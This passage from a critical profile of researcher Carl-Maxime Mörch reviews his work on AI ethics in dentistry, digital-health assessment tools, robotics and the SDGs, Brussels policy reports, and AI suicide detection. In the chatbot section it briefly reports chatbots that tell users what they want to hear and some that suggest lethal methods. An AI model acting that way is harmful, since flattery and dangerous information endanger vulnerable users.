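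The contractor will write separate documents for patients, clinicians, developers, and policy makers and researchers, largely as the Delphi results had suggested. The steering committee includes people with lived experience of mental health or substance use problems. The Mental Health Commission of Canada also says that safety cannot depend only on clinicians, developers and patients, and wants recommendations on regulation and oversight. In principle, this addresses the Canada Protocol's main weakness, but adoption of the guidance will also be voluntary. The full version will appear in 2027, according to CCSA's *National Guidance for AI in Mental and Substance Use Health Care*.

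Clinicians can already find shorter advice in the tip sheets in Mental Health Research Canada's *AI in Mental Health and Substance Use Health*, which cover confidentiality, checking what an AI tool produces, and talking to clients who may already use one for emotional support. That last situation hardly arises in the Canada Protocol, which was written for teams with projects of their own.

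## Later research, Brussels policy work and public positions on AI

### Ethics in dentistry

After his doctorate, Mörch carried out a similar literature review in dentistry, where software now examines X-rays and suggests treatment, and published it as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Dentistry* (Mörch, Atsu and colleagues, 2021). Eight specialists in dentistry, AI and ethics analysed the papers. This was an improvement on his thesis, where everyone who coded the papers came from suicide prevention.

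The team searched five databases, found 1,553 records and kept 178 studies, which covered 53 different uses of AI. Only 22 (12.4%) raised an ethical issue about the AI, and the share had not risen in recent years. In the suicide review, the share was 22%. Dentists may see less at stake in a misread X-ray, though the two teams may also have counted differently.

Prudence came up most often (10 times), followed by equity and privacy (8 each), responsibility (6), and democratic participation and solidarity (4 each). All six are principles of the Montreal Declaration, which was also a source for the Canada Protocol. The counts add up to 40, although the abstract gives a total of 45 issues.

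Mörch drew practical advice from the review in an interview for Dental Tribune's *Ethical guidelines missing in field of dentistry and AI, researchers say*. He said there were then about 100 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but none for dentists. He advised dentists to ask manufacturers how they had reached their conclusions, and to settle who would be responsible for malpractice before using a tool.

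He also thought that dentists should know exactly how a program had reached its conclusion and explain this to the patient. That asks too much, because the researchers used neural networks in 42% of the studies, and even the people who build these often can't say why one gave a particular answer. His demand that dentists know the limits of an AI tool, as they would those of any other technique, is more realistic. A dentist can at least find out how often the tool is wrong and what kind of patients the manufacturer tested it on. Mörch and his co-author Maxime Ducret, a dentist, later added sustainability to these questions in *Focus on Artificial Intelligence Ethics in Dentistry* (2024).

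### A scored assessment for digital health

Mörch had a smaller part in *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, by Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues. The sixth of seven authors, he contributed to the concept, investigation, editing and funding, but not to the methodology or formal analysis. FARI lists the paper under April 2024, but the journal published it in 2023.

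The team began with 56 tools for responsible digital technology. The makers had not explained how they developed 82% of the tools, and had not reported checking the quality of any. The Canada Protocol, with its documented Delphi consultation, was unusually well made by that standard.

The new tool goes further than the Canada Protocol because it has a pass mark. Assessors first screen a product against basic requirements, such as published evidence that it is safe and effective. If the product fails, any overall score is invalid. Otherwise, they grade it from A to D on up to 14 attributes, including data governance and environmental impact. A chatbot company would therefore need published evidence of safety before it could claim a valid score, though the tool, like the Protocol, is voluntary.

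Lehoux and colleagues tested the tool in two ways. They sent 799 invitations to a Delphi consultation, and 26 experts completed the first round and 14 the second. The experts reached consensus on 22 of 26 survey items (85%). But consensus required only 51% of the experts to give an item one of the top two ratings, with limits on how widely the ratings could vary. The Canada Protocol's team had required 80% to keep an item unchanged.

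Two researchers from the team that had developed the tool then independently assessed 25 real products and agreed almost perfectly on nearly everything. When start-ups had published too little about their products, a third team member filled the gaps with text adapted from other developers' websites. The assessors agreed only moderately on "human agency" at first, so the team rewrote the definition and they repeated the assessment. The result shows that people who know the tool well interpret the same text in the same way. A hospital manager using it for the first time, with half the information missing, might apply it much less reliably.

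### Robots and the Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations has 17 Sustainable Development Goals, divided into 169 targets, on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Mörch's work on robotics and these goals began with a workshop in 2021. *The Role of Robotics in Achieving the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals*, by Mai, Vanderborght and colleagues, summarises what the workshop's panellists discussed and proposed. Mörch is the last of its 15 authors.

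The measurements came in a later paper, *Robotics* (Haidegger, Mai and colleagues, 2023), on which Mörch is one of three equal lead authors. The team adapted a method that other researchers had used for AI. Its members listed ways in which robots could help or hinder each target, checked them against 319 references, and graded the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Robots already on the market and in use, with results likely to apply elsewhere | 3 |
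| B | Robots for one particular problem, with results that may not apply elsewhere | 2 |
| C | Anecdotal studies, or robots still in development | 1 |
| D | Theory or speculation | 0 |

The team gave each target the grade of its most significant impact, averaged over three reviewers, and divided each goal's points by the maximum possible.

The main result is that robotics could enable 46% of the targets and inhibit 19%, but these percentages are weighted scores rather than counts of targets. Suppose a goal has four targets. Robots on the market help with one, prototypes might help with two, and robots have no effect on the fourth. The targets get 3, 1, 1 and 0 points, or 5 out of a possible 12. The goal therefore scores 42%, even though robots could help with three of its four targets.

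Robots scored highest on the environmental goals (53%), where they can monitor water quality or detect illegal logging. They scored 47% on the social goals and 42% on the economic ones. On the negative side, factories that automate may move back to rich countries and take jobs from poorer ones, robots can make oil extraction cheaper, and designers often fail to make exoskeletons that fit women.

Haidegger and colleagues conclude that the overall influence is positive, but the scores can't establish this. A robot that plants trees does not compensate a worker who has lost a job, so subtracting 19 from 46 means little. The grades also depend heavily on how developed a technology is, so a common robot that does a little good may outscore a prototype that could do a lot. The "international panel of experts" consisted of the paper's nine authors, whom the team had chosen partly for their standing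 in robotics. They were largely grading their own field, though they recorded its harms in some detail.

### Advice to the Brussels region

FARI's conference reports are the best record of Mörch's policy work, but most of the advice in them came from other people. He edited the 2022 report by Mazijn and colleagues, who included researchers and regional officials, and the 2023 report, *FARI Conference 2023*, by Haned, Karagianni and Verstraete. In both years a committee of observers attended the sessions and drew up recommendations for the region. Mörch presumably agreed with much of what he edited, but not every recommendation can be attributed to him.

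The most concrete recommendation is a public register of algorithms. In 2022 the observers proposed one for the whole region, like those of Amsterdam and Copenhagen, and the 2023 report again called for "algorithm repositories". Without a register, people may not know that software played a part in a decision about them.

*FARI calls for responsible and ethical AI at Tech.eu summit 2023* (Nidoy, 2023) describes one of FARI's pilot projects, software that finds online advertisements for animals and classifies them by whether they comply with the law. An entry for this software in the register could tell sellers that it exists, what data it uses and whom to contact if it has wrongly flagged their advertisement. The entry wouldn't show whether the software was accurate, and the register would depend on public bodies declaring the systems they use.

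Progress on a Brussels AI register has been slow. FARI's programme for 24 November 2026, four years after the first proposal, still included a workshop called "What belongs in a Brussels AI register?"

The 2022 observers also suggested that public authorities use their purchasing to influence how companies develop AI. They gave this only a sentence, but it may be the strongest idea in the report, because a public body can refuse to buy a system whose maker won't document it. The Canada Protocol could only recommend that makers document their systems.

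Both reports put most emphasis on involving residents, especially those from marginalised groups, in designing and evaluating AI. Haned and colleagues are fair about the difficulties, noting that consultation takes time and money, can slow a project down, and requires offline training for people without internet access. But the 2023 report has a serious editing mistake that Mörch, as editor, should have caught. Under a heading about "robust safeguards" for critical uses of AI, it repeats the recommendation on citizen engagement word for word, and so proposes no specific safeguards.

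His contribution to the 2024 report is less clear. *Summary FARI Brussels Conference 2024*, by Avci and Jousset, names him as editor, while FARI's web page for it, *Summary* (Avci, Jousset and Mörch, 2025), lists him as a co-author. Few people would disagree with the report's general conclusions, for example that AI must respect human dignity and privacy, but it makes no specific recommendations to the region, so an official in Brussels would not know what to do next.

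### Suicide detection in 2019 and 2025

Mörch gives more of his own opinions in the slides for his October 2025 webinar, organised by APPEA, a French-language association for child and adolescent psychology. He writes that recent studies show AI to be convincingly mature and effective at detecting suicide risk, particularly with data from clinics and health systems, and cites a 2022 systematic review by Lejeune and colleagues.

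He was far more cautious in his 2019 thesis, where he called false positives the field's main error. In 2021, *Épisode 16* of I.A. Café, a podcast from Université Laval, looked back on a meeting with him. Its listed topics include false positives and self-fulfilling prophecies, the danger that labelling people as suicidal could make them more suicidal.

The 2025 claim is too strong. In the cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled that year, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide. Research had grown since Mörch's thesis, but that growth doesn't show that clinicians can rely on the algorithms.

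A more limited version of his claim is easier to defend. One of his examples is Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline that by 2017 was developing an algorithm to move the people at highest risk up the queue. If 200 people are waiting and 20 are at high risk, a detector with the accuracy assumed earlier for Quebec (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would flag 18 of those 20 and 9 of the other 180. Two out of three flags would be correct, compared with 1 in 419 for Quebec. The task is also easier, because the helpline needs to know who is in danger now, not who will die within a year. A false positive only means that someone gets an answer sooner than necessary while others wait a little longer.

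Mörch still had doubts about how people would use detection. In his slides, he mentions clinicians who don't know how to use these tools, and asks whether detecting a risk amounts to a diagnosis and who is legally responsible. He also quotes his former supervisor, Brian Mishara, who thinks computers may often judge the level of risk as well as people do, but that a human must ask the person about their intentions. The performance of traditional risk scales suggests that matching human judgement is a modest achievement.

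The slides also mention Crisis Text Line's questionable sharing of data with Loris.ai, a commercial company. He had warned of similar commercial misuse in his thesis, in the form of targeted advertising.

### Chatbots, personal data and the law

Mörch is harsher about chatbots. In his view, they do not follow best practice in suicide prevention or mental health, and they are not always reliable. He mentions companion apps that promise always to be there, chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and some that suggest lethal methods. He also refers to news of suicides linked to chatbots, but does not say that the chatbots caused them. He is similarly careful about "chatbot psychosis", a proposed name for paranoia or delusions that begin or get worse as someone uses a chatbot. He sees it as an example of how new technologies tend to bring new diagnoses.

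These slides summarise news reports, other people's research and advice from professional bodies, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. For practical advice, Mörch passes on a page from suicide.ca, a suicide prevention service in Quebec. According to the page, general-purpose chatbots do not really understand emotions, may give dangerous information and have no training in keeping people safe. The service's own staff can assess the risk and know what help is available locally. The page also says ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, but that limit would not protect the 15-year-old in the earlier example.

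Mörch counts more than 200 ethical declarations on AI, about twice the number he gave in the dentistry interview, and still finds products with little or no protection for vulnerable users. He concludes that AI urgently needs a much stronger practical and professional framework. The need for a practical framework is hard to dispute, and his own checklist was an early attempt at one. Professional rules are less promising here because they bind psychologists, and most people who build chatbots don't belong to a profession with such rules.

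Mörch tells the psychologists about two provisions of the European Union's AI Act that can apply to those companies. The Act treats emotion recognition systems as high-risk where it does not ban them, and it requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. Neither provision does much about the harms he describes. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that only reads typed messages generally falls outside the definition. The disclosure rule adds little because someone who confides in a companion app every night usually knows already that it is a machine.

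At the end of the webinar, Mörch says he finds the scientific and clinical questions exciting but has three broad fears. One is that companies are collecting more and more data that can reveal people's psychological states, often without their knowledge. Another is "wild" analysis of this data, with serious consequences for the people concerned. His example is a lender that refuses someone a loan because of their Facebook data. The article he links to is about a patent Facebook had obtained for the idea, and it doesn't show that any lender had used it.

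Mörch's argument about the quality of such analysis is better. Many systems sort people by the "Big Five", a standard personality model with five broad traits. He warns that applying it literally to online data has limited validity, and that the model can't capture the full range of human emotions. A company could therefore have a lot of data about someone and still be wrong about them. People can still use such profiles, however. He cites Cambridge Analytica, which used a personality test to gather Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

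Mörch's remaining fear is that power and information are becoming concentrated in technology companies that do not specialise in health. His own career supports this concern, because he had to redesign his doctorate when private companies held the data he needed. Without such data, outside researchers can't check a company's claims about its system.

### Advanced AI

Mörch says little about more advanced AI. In the webinar he asks whether AI could become conscious and have some representation of itself, and whether it could equal or surpass human intelligence. He considers both questions central to psychology. He answered in October 2025 that AI had reached neither stage, but added that rapid progress had led some experts to think the prospect was getting closer, and that people needed to anticipate the risks. He links to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* but doesn't say which risks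 he means or how soon he expects them. His discussion reads as a short introduction to the debate for psychologists, and he makes no forecast of his own.

Mörch has apparently taken no public position on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on whether companies should pause its development. Others have discussed related questions at FARI's conferences. In 2023, members of a panel on public procurement wanted faster research and experimentation rather than a slowdown, especially in the public sector, so that the public sector would depend less on the largest technology companies. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio warned of the risks of artificial general intelligence and called for international cooperation to prevent an arms race. Mörch edited the reports of both events, but these were the speakers' views.

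He seems to appear rarely in the Belgian press, and the 2025 webinar is probably his most recent detailed public statement on AI.
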